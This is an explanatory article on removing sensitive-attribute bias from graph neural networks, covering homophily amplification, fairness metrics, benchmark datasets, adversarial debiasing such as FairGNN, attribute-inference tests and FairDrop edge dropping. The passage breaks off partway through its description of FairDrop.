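# Removing sensitive information from graph neural networks: edge dropping, feature masking, adversarial discriminators and what they cost in accuracy

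## How graph neural networks come to depend on sensitive attributes

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for network data, such as people and their friendships, or bank clients and the clients who resemble them. Each person is a node of the graph, each link is an edge, and each node has a list of numbers called its features. In node classification, the model learns from nodes that already have a label (this client repaid, that one defaulted) and predicts the labels of the others. When the nodes are people, the predictions can correlate with a sensitive attribute, a personal characteristic such as race, gender, age group or region that should not influence them. Researchers have proposed many remedies, a large group of which remove edges, features, or traces of the attribute in the model's internal vectors. Researchers disagree about how much this reduces accuracy.

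### Message passing

Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will repay. It knows each applicant's income, requested loan amount and years in their current job, and it draws an edge between any two applicants whose accounts look alike. An ordinary neural network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), would use only each applicant's own data. A GNN combines that data with data from the applicant's neighbours, a process called message passing.

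Dai and Wang (2021), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, write one layer of it as two operations:

- a_v = AGGREGATE(the vectors h_u of all neighbours u of node v)
- new h_v = COMBINE(h_v, a_v)

The vector h_v, the node's representation, starts as the node's row of features, and each layer updates it. AGGREGATE condenses the neighbours' vectors into one, often by averaging them, and COMBINE merges the result with the node's own vector. After the first layer, each vector includes information from the node's neighbours, so a second layer adds information from the neighbours' neighbours. After k layers, the representation reflects all nodes within k steps. A classifier then predicts the label from the final vector.

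The common architectures, or backbones, differ mainly in how they weight a node and its neighbours. A graph convolutional network (GCN) takes a weighted average of them, with weights that depend on how many edges each has. A graph attention network (GAT) learns the weights. GraphSAGE uses a sample of the neighbours, and a graph isomorphism network (GIN) can learn how much weight to give a node's own vector relative to its neighbours' vectors. All of them rely on neighbours tending to share a label. For example, the average of twenty similar applicants' rows is a less noisy guide to whether an applicant will repay than that applicant's row alone.

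### Why deleting the sensitive column is not enough

Leaving gender out of the table doesn't stop the bank's model from using it, for two reasons, one old and one newer.

One long-standing reason models depend on sensitive attributes, even without a graph, is that other columns act as proxies for them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage*, hid one column at a time from a dataset of 1,000 German bank clients and trained a one-layer MLP and a one-layer GCN on the rest. With gender hidden, men and women still received favourable predictions at different rates. Hiding certain other columns almost always narrowed the difference, so those columns must have contained information about gender.

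A graph neural network can pick up gender from an applicant's neighbours even when gender is not an input. Suppose that in a bank's data, men have spent an average of 8 years in their current job and women 4. A woman and a man have each spent exactly 8 years in theirs, and their rows match in every other column, so an MLP would give them the same output. Three of the woman's four neighbours are women, with 3, 4 and 5 years, and the fourth is a man with 8, which gives an average of 5. Three of the man's four neighbours are men, with 7, 8 and 9 years, and the fourth is a woman with 4, which gives an average of 7. If the network adds the neighbours' average to each applicant's own value, the woman ends up with 13 and the man with 15. Their representations differ only because their neighbours do.

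Graph neural networks come to depend on sensitive attributes because people tend to connect with others like themselves. A graph has sensitive homophily when most of its edges join nodes with the same sensitive attribute. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) calls it a recurring observation that graph structure and message passing carry sensitive attributes into predictions even when the inputs exclude them.

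Propagation can also turn a harmless column into a proxy for a sensitive attribute. On the German data, Wang and colleagues tracked how strongly each column correlated with gender after successive rounds of propagation. The seventh column was roughly unrelated to gender at first but became highly correlated with it. On a second dataset of credit-card holders, the correlations barely changed. Checking the raw table may therefore miss columns that become proxies after propagation, and how many it misses depends on the graph.

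### The amplification rule

A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Take any linear score of the features, such as years in the job, and let it average m_A in group A and m_B in group B, with a gap g = m_A − m_B. Let P_same be the share of a node's neighbours who belong to its own group and P_diff the share who do not. Assume that both groups have the same shares, and that a neighbour is on average a typical member of its group. The neighbours' average then has an expected score of

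- P_same · m_A + P_diff · m_B for a node in group A,
- P_same · m_B + P_diff · m_A for a node in group B.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (P_same − P_diff) · g. The nodes already differed by g before any mixing, and a linear score of a sum is the sum of the scores, so after the network adds the neighbours' average the expected gap is

g(1 + P_same − P_diff).

For the loan applicants, with three in four neighbours from the same group, a gap of 4 years becomes 4 × 1.5 = 6. In *FairSIN*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove a corresponding theorem that if a linear score can identify the group at all, and neighbours are more likely to be from the same group, this update widens the expected margin in favour of the true group. They also trained a predictor of the sensitive attribute on features from before and after message passing, and it gave the correct value a higher probability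 with the later features.

Because the two shares sum to one, the factor is twice P_same. It is 2 when no neighbours are cross-group, 1 when half are, and less than 1 when most are.

Real graphs vary widely on that scale. In Pokec-n, a sample of a Slovak social network with region as the sensitive attribute, Yang and colleagues count an average of 16.53 neighbours per user, of whom 0.73 come from the other region. P_diff is then about 0.04 and the factor about 1.91, close to the maximum. In Bail, a graph of criminal defendants with race as the sensitive attribute, the average is 34.04 neighbours, of whom 15.79 are from the other group, and the factor is about 1.07. Both totals seem to count each node as its own neighbour. Correcting for that lowers the Bail factor to about 1.04 and leaves the Pokec-n factor at about 1.91. A method that works by reducing homophily therefore has much more to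 reduce in Pokec-n than in Bail.

The rule concerns expected scores and does not translate directly into error rates or unequal decisions. Whether a classifier can separate two groups depends on the distance between their averages and the spread within each group, and message passing changes both. In the simplest case, a network averages a node's vector with its neighbours' vectors instead of adding theirs to it. Wang and colleagues show that this shrinks the distance between the group means, multiplying it by 2χ − 1, where χ is the share of same-group nodes in the average. The spread within each group also shrinks, because each new vector averages over many people.

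Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, worked out when the loss of noise wins. They measure bias by an upper bound on the information that the representations hold about the sensitive attribute. For two groups of equal size, their condition for message passing to increase it comes to roughly

(P_same − P_diff)² × (number of vectors in the average) > 1.

Pokec-n meets the condition, with a value of 0.91² × 16.5, or about 14. Bail does not, with a value of about 0.2. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it doesn't settle whether message passing makes bias worse. It does correct the common belief that message passing always does so. Homophily has to be strong enough, and the level required is lower in dense graphs than in sparse ones.

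Where neighbours share a label, message passing separates the representations of repayers and defaulters in the same way that it separates those of men and women. The separation by label is why message passing improves accuracy. *FairProp* (2026) notes that edges carry both task-relevant information and sensitive correlation, so correcting for the correlation disturbs the task-relevant information.

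### Measuring the gap

Nearly all of this literature reports two measures of unfairness. Write s for the sensitive attribute, y for the true label and ŷ for the prediction, each either 0 or 1:

- ΔSP = |P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1)|
- ΔEO = |P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 1)|

ΔSP, the statistical parity difference, is the gap between the groups in the rate of positive predictions. ΔEO, the equal opportunity difference, is the same gap among people whose true label is positive. Both are given here in percentage points, and lower is better.

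Suppose the bank has 100 male and 100 female applicants, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay. The model approves 55 men, 48 of whom would repay, and 35 women, 30 of whom would repay. The approval rates are 55% and 35%, so ΔSP is 20 points. Among applicants who would repay, the rates are 48/60 = 80% for men and 30/40 = 75% for women, so ΔEO is 5 points. The model classifies 166 of the 200 applicants correctly, an accuracy of 83%.

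The two measures can disagree sharply. A perfect model would approve exactly the 60 men and 40 women who repay. Its ΔEO would be zero, but its ΔSP would be 20 because the groups' true repayment rates differ by that much (the base-rate gap). A model that approves everybody would score zero on both measures without distinguishing who will repay. Its accuracy is 50% here, but a model that gives everyone the same answer would be more accurate on data where that answer is usually correct. Such a model can therefore combine respectable accuracy with a tiny ΔSP.

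AUC helps to catch this, though not always. It is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If three repayers have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two defaulters have 0.6 and 0.2, the repayer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 83%. A model that gives everyone the same score gets 50%, the same as random guessing. But AUC doesn't depend on the approval threshold, so a model can rank applicants quite well and still approve all of them, which gives it a good AUC and a ΔSP of zero.

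### The benchmark graphs

Three of the six graphs that recur in the experiments contain real social links. Dai and Wang sampled two of them, Pokec-z and Pokec-n, by province from the 2012 data of Pokec, the most popular social network in Slovakia. In both, the sensitive attribute is the user's region and the label is the user's working field. For the third, they combined the 2016–17 statistics of about 400 NBA players with the links between those players on Twitter. The task is to predict whether a player earns more than the median salary, and the sensitive attribute is nationality (US or overseas).

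The German, Bail and Credit datasets were originally tables. Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, turned them into graphs by drawing an edge between each pair of rows whose similarity passed a threshold. The threshold was 80% of the maximum similarity for German, 60% for Bail and 70% for Credit. Clients connected in the German graph may therefore never have met. The graph in the loan example is built the same way.

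| Graph | Nodes | What an edge means | Sensitive attribute | Label | Same-group edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 67,797 | link on a social network | region | working field | 95% |
| Pokec-n | 66,569 | link on a social network | region | working field | 95% |
| NBA | 403 | link on Twitter | US or overseas | salary above median | 72% |
| German | 1,000 | similar credit accounts | gender | good or bad credit risk | 80% |
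| Bail | 18,876 | similar criminal records and demographics | race | bail or no bail | 52% |
| Credit | 30,000 | similar spending and payment | age, split at 25 | default or no default | 96% |

The shares of same-group edges for the social graphs come from Jiang and colleagues. The shares for the other three are calculated from the edge counts in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024).

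A high share of same-group edges is less striking when one group is much larger than the other. About nine in ten people in Credit belong to the larger age group, so most edges would stay inside it even if people were linked at random. The amplification rule is also less accurate here because it assumes that both groups mix alike. When they don't, the factor is the sum of the two groups' separate same-group shares. By Qian and colleagues' counts, those shares are about 98% in the larger group and 58% in the smaller, so the factor for Credit is about 1.56, lower than the 1.92 calculated from the overall share.

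The name Pokec also refers to graphs of two sizes. *Fairness-Aware Node Representation Learning* (2021) kept only users with complete region and working-field entries, which cut Pokec-z to 7,659 nodes and Pokec-n to 6,185. Later work has used both sizes, and Sasaki (2025), in *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, lists them as separate datasets. By Sasaki's counts, only 6,299 of the 66,569 users in the large Pokec-n have both a recorded attribute and a label. The others matter mostly as neighbours, and the small version leaves them out. Results reported for "Pokec-n" in two papers may therefore come from different experiments.

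### What the edges add: an early test

In a comparison that much of the later work cites, Dai and Wang trained an MLP, which uses only features, and a GCN, which uses features and edges, on the same labelled nodes (500 for each Pokec graph, 100 for NBA) and averaged the results over five runs.

| Graph | Accuracy, MLP to GCN | ΔSP, MLP to GCN | ΔEO, MLP to GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 65.3 to 70.2 | 3.8 to 9.9 | 2.2 to 9.1 |
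| Pokec-n | 63.1 to 70.5 | 3.3 to 9.6 | 7.1 to 12.8 |
| NBA | 63.6 to 71.2 | 6.0 to 7.9 | 6.1 to 17.8 |

On Pokec-z, using the edges raised accuracy by five points and more than doubled ΔSP. The ΔSP result on NBA is weaker than it looks in the table, since the two figures have standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.3. A GAT had about the same accuracy as the GCN and similarly poor fairness.

Dai and Wang also ran a third kind of model, an MLP with extra features from DeepWalk, a method that encodes a node's position in the graph as a vector. This model passes no messages, and on Pokec-z it fell between the other two, with an accuracy of 68.6 and a ΔSP of 6.9. So a user's position in the network is itself evidence of region, and any method of adding graph information to a model can add that evidence too.

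Qian and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 and only partly reproduced the earlier result. For each model, they used the fairest training epoch among those close to its best scores. On Pokec-z, the GCN still had a larger ΔSP than the MLP, but the gap was small (4.8 against 2.8). On NBA, the order reversed, with 2.0 for the GCN and 4.0 for the MLP. Their rule for choosing an epoch favours fair models, which may account for part of the change.

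Bail fits the theory poorly. Its amplification factor is barely above 1, yet in the same runs ΔSP rose from 0.8 with the MLP to 7.4 with the GCN. One likely reason is that the rule treats a neighbour as a typical member of its group, while in a graph built from similarity a node's neighbours resemble that particular node. ΔSP also depends on how the classifier uses the scores, which the rule does not account for. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, note that topology amplifies bias in some studies and mitigates it in others, and they call reconciling these results an open problem.

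Researchers have drawn three lessons from this. Designers of filtering methods conclude that the attribute should be removed from the edges, features and representations through which it leaks, and they report keeping most of the accuracy. One such method is Dai and Wang's FairGNN, which trains the classifier against a second network that tries to guess the attribute. Yang and colleagues, who use the word "filtering" as a criticism of such methods, respond that the same edges and features hold information the classifier needs. They propose neutralisation, which adds features from neighbours in other groups until the sensitive information cancels out. Qian and colleagues question the evidence both sides use. They argue that the edges in the usual benchmark graphs contribute so little to prediction that comparisons on those graphs cannot show how much accuracy filtering loses.

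## Training against a discriminator that guesses the sensitive attribute

A node classifier computes each prediction only from the node's representation. If representations have the same distribution in both groups, the predictions do too, and ΔSP is zero. This is the best argument for cleaning the representation instead of the data. Proxy columns, same-group edges and message passing all affect the prediction through that one vector, so a designer can deal with them together without knowing which column or edge is responsible. Any other classifier later built on the same vectors also benefits.

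It is hard to tell whether the two distributions match. A representation may have 128 numbers, and comparing the groups' averages for each number would miss most of the ways the distributions can differ. Adversarial methods therefore train a second network, the discriminator or adversary, to guess the sensitive attribute from the representation, while the first network learns to make those guesses fail.

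### Filters for graph embeddings

*Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings* (Bose and Hamilton, 2019) brought this idea to graphs. Bose and Hamilton consider a recommender system that learns a vector for each user and each film and predicts ratings from pairs of vectors. They imagine a user pressing a button to make the system ignore their gender, and expecting the same recommendations whatever their gender is. The system scores thousands of films per user, so enforcing this film by film is impractical. Bose and Hamilton instead require zero mutual information between the user's vector and the attribute, which means that knowing the vector doesn't help in guessing the attribute.

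Each attribute has its own filter, a small network that turns the user's vector into another of the same length. For a user who wants both gender and age ignored, the system averages the outputs of the two filters. Training picks a random subset of the attributes at every step, so that the filters also work in combination. The loss for each edge is

edge-prediction loss + λ × (log-probability that the discriminators assign to the user's attributes).

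Training adjusts the filters and the embedding to lower this loss and the discriminators to raise it, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Bose and Hamilton updated the discriminators five times for every update of the main model, because fewer updates gave the main model too weak a signal.

The mutual information between the user vectors and the sensitive attribute provably goes to zero as λ, the weight on the adversarial loss, goes to infinity, if the networks have enough capacity and the discriminators reach their optimum. Giving every user the same vector also brings it to zero, trivially. With a finite λ, the model accepts some leakage to keep some accuracy.

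To measure the leakage, Bose and Hamilton froze the trained model and trained a new classifier to predict each attribute from the filtered vectors. On MovieLens, which has about a million film ratings by 6,040 users, the AUC for gender fell from 71.2% to 51.1%, almost chance. The typical error in the predicted ratings rose about 17%, from 0.865 to 1.01. Bose and Hamilton report a loss of accuracy of roughly 10% across MovieLens and a second dataset, from Reddit. Training the filters for gender, age and occupation jointly removed more gender information than training against gender alone, which left an AUC of 53.2%. They attribute this to correlations between the three attributes.

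The method did much worse on Freebase, a database of facts, where three types of entity served as the sensitive attributes. The new classifier's AUC fell only from 97–99% to 77–81%, while the average rank of the correct answer worsened from 285 to 542. An entity's type is presumably very relevant to which facts hold for it, so the filters could not remove the type information without damaging the predictions. Near-complete removal with a moderate loss of accuracy is possible, as on MovieLens, but it depends on how closely the attribute is tied to the task.

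### FairGNN's four parts

Bose and Hamilton's method needs the sensitive attribute of every user and does not use node features. Dai and Wang designed FairGNN to classify nodes that have features when few people have disclosed the attribute. In their Pokec-z experiments, they give the model the sensitive attribute, region, for 200 of the 67,797 users.

The first part is an ordinary GNN classifier, such as a GCN or GAT. It computes a representation h for each node, and a linear layer with weights w turns h into a predicted probability, ŷ = σ(h · w), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The classifier's loss, L_C, is the usual cross-entropy, which averages −log(probability given to the true label) over the labelled nodes.

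A second GNN, the estimator, fills in the missing sensitive attributes. It trains on the 200 users whose region is known, using its own cross-entropy loss L_E, and produces an estimate ŝ for everyone else. Homophily causes the fairness problem, but it helps the estimator because a user's friends are good evidence of the user's region. On Pokec-z the estimator reached an AUC of 80%, against 69% for an MLP that did not use the edges.

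The adversary, f_A, takes a representation and outputs the probability that ŝ is 1. Its score is

L_A = average of log f_A(h) over nodes with ŝ = 1 + average of log(1 − f_A(h)) over nodes with ŝ = 0.

The adversary adjusts its weights to raise this score, and the classifier adjusts the representations to lower it.

Adversarial training is notoriously unstable, so Dai and Wang added a covariance penalty that acts on the predictions directly:

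L_R = |Cov(ŝ, ŷ)|.

When ŝ is 0 or 1, the covariance equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), where p is the share of nodes with ŝ = 1, and m₁ and m₀ are the average predictions for nodes with ŝ = 1 and ŝ = 0. For a bank with equal numbers of men and women and average predictions of 0.55 and 0.35, it is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. The penalty is therefore a smoothed version of ΔSP, computed with estimated groups and with probabilities in place of yes-or-no decisions.

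The smoothing can hide differences in approval rates. Suppose every man gets a score of 0.6, while half the women get 0.9 and half get 0.3. Both groups average 0.6, so the covariance between score and gender is zero, but a threshold of 0.5 approves all the men and only half the women.

The full objective combines the four terms. The classifier and estimator minimise, and the adversary maximises,

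L_C + L_E + α·L_R + β·L_A.

Dai and Wang print the last term with a minus sign, which is correct if L_A is the adversary's loss rather than its score. They train the estimator alone first, then update all three networks together. They set α to 100 and β to 1 with a GCN, and α to 2 and β to 0.1 with a GAT. α and β can't be compared directly, because the covariance is much smaller than the adversary's score. Raising the adversary's weight lowered ΔSP at first and then increased it, which Dai and Wang attribute to the difficulty of optimising against a heavily weighted adversary.

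### The theorem and its conditions

An adversary that trains on estimated attributes might seem to protect only the estimated groups. Dai and Wang prove that it can protect the true ones. If the contest between classifier and adversary reaches its global minimum, FairGNN satisfies statistical parity for the true attribute s, under two conditions:

1. Among people with the same true attribute, the estimate ŝ is independent of the representation h.
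2. The estimate carries some information, so that P(s = 1 | ŝ = 1) differs from P(s = 1 | ŝ = 0).

The proof is short. At the global minimum, the representations have the same distribution in both estimated groups. Write a and b for the two probabilities in the second condition. By the first condition, each estimated group is just a mixture of the two true groups, in proportions a to 1 − a and b to 1 − b. Subtracting one mixture from the other gives

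(difference between estimated groups) = (a − b) × (difference between true groups).

The left side is zero and a − b is not, so the true groups have the same distribution as well.

The same equation applies short of the minimum, where real training always stops. If 80% of the people with ŝ = 1 have s = 1, and 30% of those with ŝ = 0 do, then a − b is 0.5, and any difference that remains between the estimated groups is twice as large between the true ones. A poor estimator does no harm at the exact minimum, but it does more harm the further from the minimum training stops. This is consistent with Dai and Wang's experiment, in which replacing the estimator with the weaker MLP made ΔSP slightly worse.

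The first condition is doubtful. Dai and Wang argue that it generally holds because the estimator and the classifier share no parameters, but both networks use the same features and edges. If nearly all the friends of a user from region A live in region B, the estimator will probably put that user in B, and message passing will also give the user a representation typical of B. The estimator's errors are then correlated with the classifier's output, so the condition fails specifically for people whose neighbours are mostly from the other group.

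The theorem's minimum also assumes the best possible adversary, but Dai and Wang use a linear one in their experiments. A linear adversary of this kind can do no better than a constant guess when the two groups have the same average representation, however much they differ in spread or shape.

### The 2021 results

| Graph | Accuracy, GCN to FairGNN | AUC, GCN to FairGNN | ΔSP, GCN to FairGNN | ΔEO, GCN to FairGNN |
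|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 70.2 to 70.0 | 77.2 to 76.7 | 9.9 to 0.9 | 9.1 to 1.7 |
| Pokec-n | 70.5 to 70.1 | 75.1 to 74.9 | 9.6 to 0.8 | 12.8 to 1.1 |
| NBA | 71.2 to 71.1 | 78.3 to 77.0 | 7.9 to 1.0 | 17.8 to 1.2 |

These are averages over five runs with a GCN backbone, and the GAT results are similar. FairGNN removed about nine-tenths of ΔSP and lost at most 0.4 points of accuracy. It also beat the simplest remedy, an MLP that ignores the edges, which was less accurate and had a larger ΔSP on all three graphs. Later measurements by other teams are less favourable to FairGNN.

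Dai and Wang also ran Bose and Hamilton's method, which reached an accuracy of 65.9 and a ΔSP of 3.1 on Pokec-z. The test was hard for this method because it had no node features and only 200 known attributes for its discriminators.

When Dai and Wang removed either the adversary or the covariance penalty from FairGNN, ΔSP rose well above the full model's but stayed well below the plain GNN's, so the adversary contributes. However, a low ΔSP alone is not evidence that the adversary has removed the sensitive attribute from the representation, because the covariance penalty lowers ΔSP whether or not the attribute is still there.

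### What an adversary scores when it has learned nothing

An adversary that finds no trace of the attribute can still guess the larger group every time. In Pokec-n, the groups stand at 2.46 to 1, so this guess is right for 2.46/3.46 = 71% of users. If the adversary gives everyone the same probability, its best choice is 0.71 for the larger group, and its average cross-entropy is

−(0.71 × ln 0.71 + 0.29 × ln 0.29) ≈ 0.60 nats,

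where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The familiar figures of 50% and 0.69 apply only to groups of equal size.

| Graph | Group ratio | Accuracy with no information | Loss with no information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 1.00 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Pokec-z | 1.84 | 65% | 0.65 |
| Pokec-n | 2.46 | 71% | 0.60 |
| NBA | 2.77 | 73% | 0.58 |

On Pokec-n, an adversary accuracy of 71% may reflect no leakage at all, though someone who expects 50% from guessing would read it as heavy leakage. An accuracy of 60%, or a loss of 0.69, is worse than a constant guess would achieve, so it is evidence of a badly trained adversary, but the same reader could mistake it for success by the classifier.

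FairGNN's formula for L_A averages over each group separately, so both groups have equal weight and the theoretical minimum is −log 4 (−0.69 from each group) even when the groups differ in size. Code that averages over all nodes instead has the lower chance levels in the table. The theorem still holds, but the target value changes. AUC avoids this problem because an uninformative adversary scores 50% whatever the group sizes.

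### Why a defeated adversary does not prove that the information is gone

An adversary's loss also gives a lower bound on the leakage. The mutual information between the representation and the attribute is at least the no-information loss minus the adversary's loss. On Pokec-n, a loss of 0.50 would mean that the representations hold at least 0.10 nats of information about region. A loss of 0.60 would give a bound of zero, which doesn't rule out leakage, because a different adversary might do better on the same vectors.

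A new adversary may recover the sensitive attribute where the original failed because the new one is more powerful. A network with hidden layers can detect a difference in spread that a linear adversary misses. But even an identical network can succeed, because the original was trained on vectors that kept changing. For example, if the first number in every vector is +1 for men and −1 for women, the original adversary may learn to use it. If the classifier's next updates swap the signs, the adversary's guesses all become wrong, although that number still separates the groups perfectly. A new adversary trained on the final, frozen vectors would find the pattern at once.

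This objection comes from research on text. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to guess the author's race, using dialect as a proxy. The data had equal numbers from each group, so chance was 50%. After 50 epochs the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. They then froze the network and trained an attacker with the same architecture as the adversary on the same data, and it reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%.

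Adversarial training still helped, since an attacker on the ordinary network reached 64.5%. The pattern recurred when the task was to predict whether a tweet mentions another user. There the attackers recovered race with 63.1% accuracy, gender with 58.5% and age with 57.3%, while the adversaries stayed around 50%. Elazar and Goldberg also tried larger adversaries, heavier weights and several adversaries at once. Each helped somewhat, but none removed all the demographic information, and very heavy weights made the main task impossible to learn.

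On graphs, Bose and Hamilton tested removal the right way, by training a new classifier on frozen vectors. Their MovieLens result is the best evidence that adversarial removal can work, but the new classifier had the same capacity as the discriminators, so a stronger attacker might still recover the sensitive attributes. Dai and Wang reported ΔSP and ΔEO for FairGNN but reported no attack on its representations. *Taipan* (2026) presents an attack that infers several sensitive attributes using only auxiliary graphs, and includes FairGNN among the defences it tests.

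*MAPPING* (Song and Palanisamy, 2024) tested attribute inference on the data that goes into the network. The method cleans a graph before any GNN trains on it. It first deletes feature columns that are very strongly associated with the sensitive attribute, and columns that are less strongly associated with it but of little use for predicting the label. It then reweights the remaining columns, using an adversary and a penalty on distance covariance. Finally, it learns a weight for each edge, with a similar penalty on the predictions, and deletes edges weighted below a threshold.

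FairGNN's penalty uses ordinary covariance, which can be zero for two quantities that depend on each other, as in the example where the men all scored 0.6. Distance covariance measures whether pairs of people who are far apart in one quantity also tend to be far apart in the other, and in the underlying population it is zero only if the two quantities are independent. Computing it requires comparing every pair of nodes, which means a matrix of 900 million entries for the 30,000 people in Credit.

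Song and Palanisamy's attacker has the cleaned features and edges, everyone's label, and the true sensitive attribute of 0.3% to 20% of the people, and trains a one-layer GCN to infer everyone else's attribute. In synthetic graphs, replacing biased features and edges with unbiased ones lowered the attack's accuracy by about 10%, and features mattered more than edges. On the German dataset, they report that MAPPING limits the attack even when the attacker knows many people's attributes. With a GCN on the same dataset, MAPPING lowered ΔSP from 31.4 to 4.5 and accuracy from 72.0 to 70.8. On Bail and Credit, ΔSP fell and accuracy rose slightly.

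These attacks are relevant to whether an organisation can safely publish a cleaned graph. They don't show how much a FairGNN representation reveals, and they use a one-layer GCN, which is a fairly weak attacker.

### Equal predictions without a clean representation

Defenders of methods like FairGNN can argue that the leakage may not matter. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, one that measures creditworthiness and has the same distribution for men and women, and one that records gender. An attacker can always recover gender from it, but a classifier that gives the second number zero weight will still approve men and women at the same rate. Removing all information about gender from the representation is therefore sufficient for statistical parity but not necessary, and anyone who cares only about the bank's decisions can measure ΔSP on them directly.

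How much any remaining leakage of the sensitive attribute matters depends on who else will use the vectors. If men and women are equally represented, an attacker that identifies gender with 56% accuracy predicts "man" 2 × 56 − 100 = 12 points more often for men than for women. The attacker is itself a classifier, so someone could build a decision rule on the same vectors with a ΔSP of 12 points, even if the original classifier has a ΔSP of zero. This is of little concern for a single classifier with published decisions, but it is a serious concern for embeddings like Bose and Hamilton's, which are used for a very large number of separate predictions, and for any vectors that leave the organisation.

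The answer also weakens the original argument for adversaries. If equal decisions are the only goal, a penalty on the predictions is simpler to train and can leave more information in the representation for the classifier. Designers can also combine an adversary with other remedies, as Yang and colleagues do in their neutralisation method, FairSIN.

### When few people have disclosed the attribute

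Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) build this reasoning into a method called FGLISA in *Fair Graph Learning with Limited Sensitive Attribute Information*. Like FairGNN, it starts with a few people whose sensitive attribute is known and infers it for the rest. They object that FairGNN's estimator treats the people who disclosed the attribute as typical. In a field dominated by men, for example, men may be more willing to state their gender, and an estimator trained on those answers will be less reliable for women.

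FGLISA learns two vectors for each person, one for information related to the sensitive attribute and one for everything else, and infers the missing attribute from the first. To keep the two separate, it uses a different kind of adversarial training, in which two small networks search for functions of the two vectors that correlate as strongly as possible, and the main model learns to reduce the highest correlation they find.

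FGLISA classifies from both the sensitive vector and the other one. Wang, Yang and colleagues kept the sensitive vector because it also contains information about the label, so discarding it would reduce accuracy. The representation therefore still leaks sensitive information, but FGLISA penalises dependence between its predictions and the inferred attribute.

A model that infers sensitive attributes while minimising unfairness can lower its measured unfairness by assigning people to the wrong group, for instance by counting an approved man as a woman. To prevent this, FGLISA fixes the inferred attributes before it applies the fairness penalty. FairGNN's objective, as Dai and Wang write it, allows this reassignment because it updates the estimator on the combined loss.

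| Graph | Accuracy, GCN to FGLISA | ΔSP, GCN to FGLISA | ΔEO, GCN to FGLISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 78.1 to 75.8 | 11.7 to 5.8 | 9.6 to 4.7 |
| Pokec-z | 69.9 to 69.5 | 7.5 to 2.7 | 6.2 to 2.8 |
| Pokec-n | 68.9 to 67.3 | 8.4 to 1.6 | 7.8 to 2.5 |

On all three graphs, FGLISA had the lowest ΔSP of the seven methods compared, but its lead over the runner-up is small. On Pokec-z, the two scored 2.7 and 3.0, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.1. The improvement over the plain GCN is much clearer, but FGLISA's accuracy was between 0.4 and 2.3 points lower than the GCN's, even though it keeps the sensitive vector.

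When the sensitive attribute is unavailable for everyone, one option is to infer a substitute from the other data and enforce fairness on that, but a bad substitute can make predictions less fair. *Grad2Fair* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method, Fairwos, on Pokec-z with a GIN backbone, and the average ΔSP rose from 3.6 to 6.5, with wide variation between runs.

Zhu and colleagues' own method, Grad2Fair, uses neither the sensitive attribute nor an estimate of it. It relies on a pattern in the loss gradients of nodes misclassified during training. A node's gradient measures how sharply its error would change if its features changed slightly. In synthetic graphs, the average gradients of the two groups' misclassified nodes differed more as Zhu and colleagues made the data more biased. The two groups' gradients hardly overlapped in the German dataset but overlapped completely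 in Pokec-z.

Grad2Fair first trains a model on only the half of the nodes that the model classifies most confidently, which exaggerates the bias. It then finds the training nodes that this model misclassifies, scales the sizes of their gradients to range from 0 to 1, and trains a new model in which each of these nodes has a weight of 1 + λ × (scaled gradient). With λ = 10, the misclassified node with the largest gradient has a weight of 11, while a correctly classified node has a weight of 1.

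With a GCN on Credit, the method lowered ΔSP from 11.9 to 4.7 and raised accuracy from 73.8 to 75.0, but ΔSP varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.6. On Pokec-n, ΔSP fell from 2.8 to 0.9 and accuracy fell from 68.6 to 67.2. On Bail with a GIN, Zhu and colleagues report a large loss in F1 score, another measure of classification quality.

They left out the exaggeration stage for Credit and Pokec-n after finding that results on such graphs could be better without it. Measuring fairness requires the sensitive attribute, so an organisation with no record of it could not have made that choice in the same way. The method also assigns the same weights whether the concern is race, age or gender. It helps a group only to the extent that the group's members are among the nodes the first model gets badly wrong, and the accompanying proof assumes that they are.

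## Dropping edges between people of the same group

Edge dropping changes the graph before the network computes anything, whereas adversarial training leaves the graph alone and tries to remove sensitive information from the representations. If message passing multiplies the gap between two groups by 1 + P_same − P_diff, deleting some same-group edges lowers that multiplier. Edge dropping needs no second network, and any backbone can use the thinned graph. However, it requires the sensitive attribute of the people at both ends of every edge, while FairGNN could start with that attribute for 200 users.

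### FairDrop step by step

Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues (2021), in *FairDrop*, turn the idea into three steps:

1. Build a mask with an entry for each pair of people, 1 if their sensitive attributes differ and 0 if they match.
2. Go through the entries at random, leaving each one as it is with probability ½ + δ and switching it (0 to 1, or 1 to 0) with probability ½ − δ.
3. Keep an edge only if its entry is now 1.

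A cross-group edge starts with a 1 and is kept with probability ½ + δ. A same-group edge starts with a 0 and is kept only if that entry switches, which has probability ½ − δ. The parameter δ ranges from 0 to ½. When δ is 0, every edge has a probability of ½ of being kept. This is ordinary edge dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting. When δ is ½, only the cross-group edges remain, and none of them are dropped.

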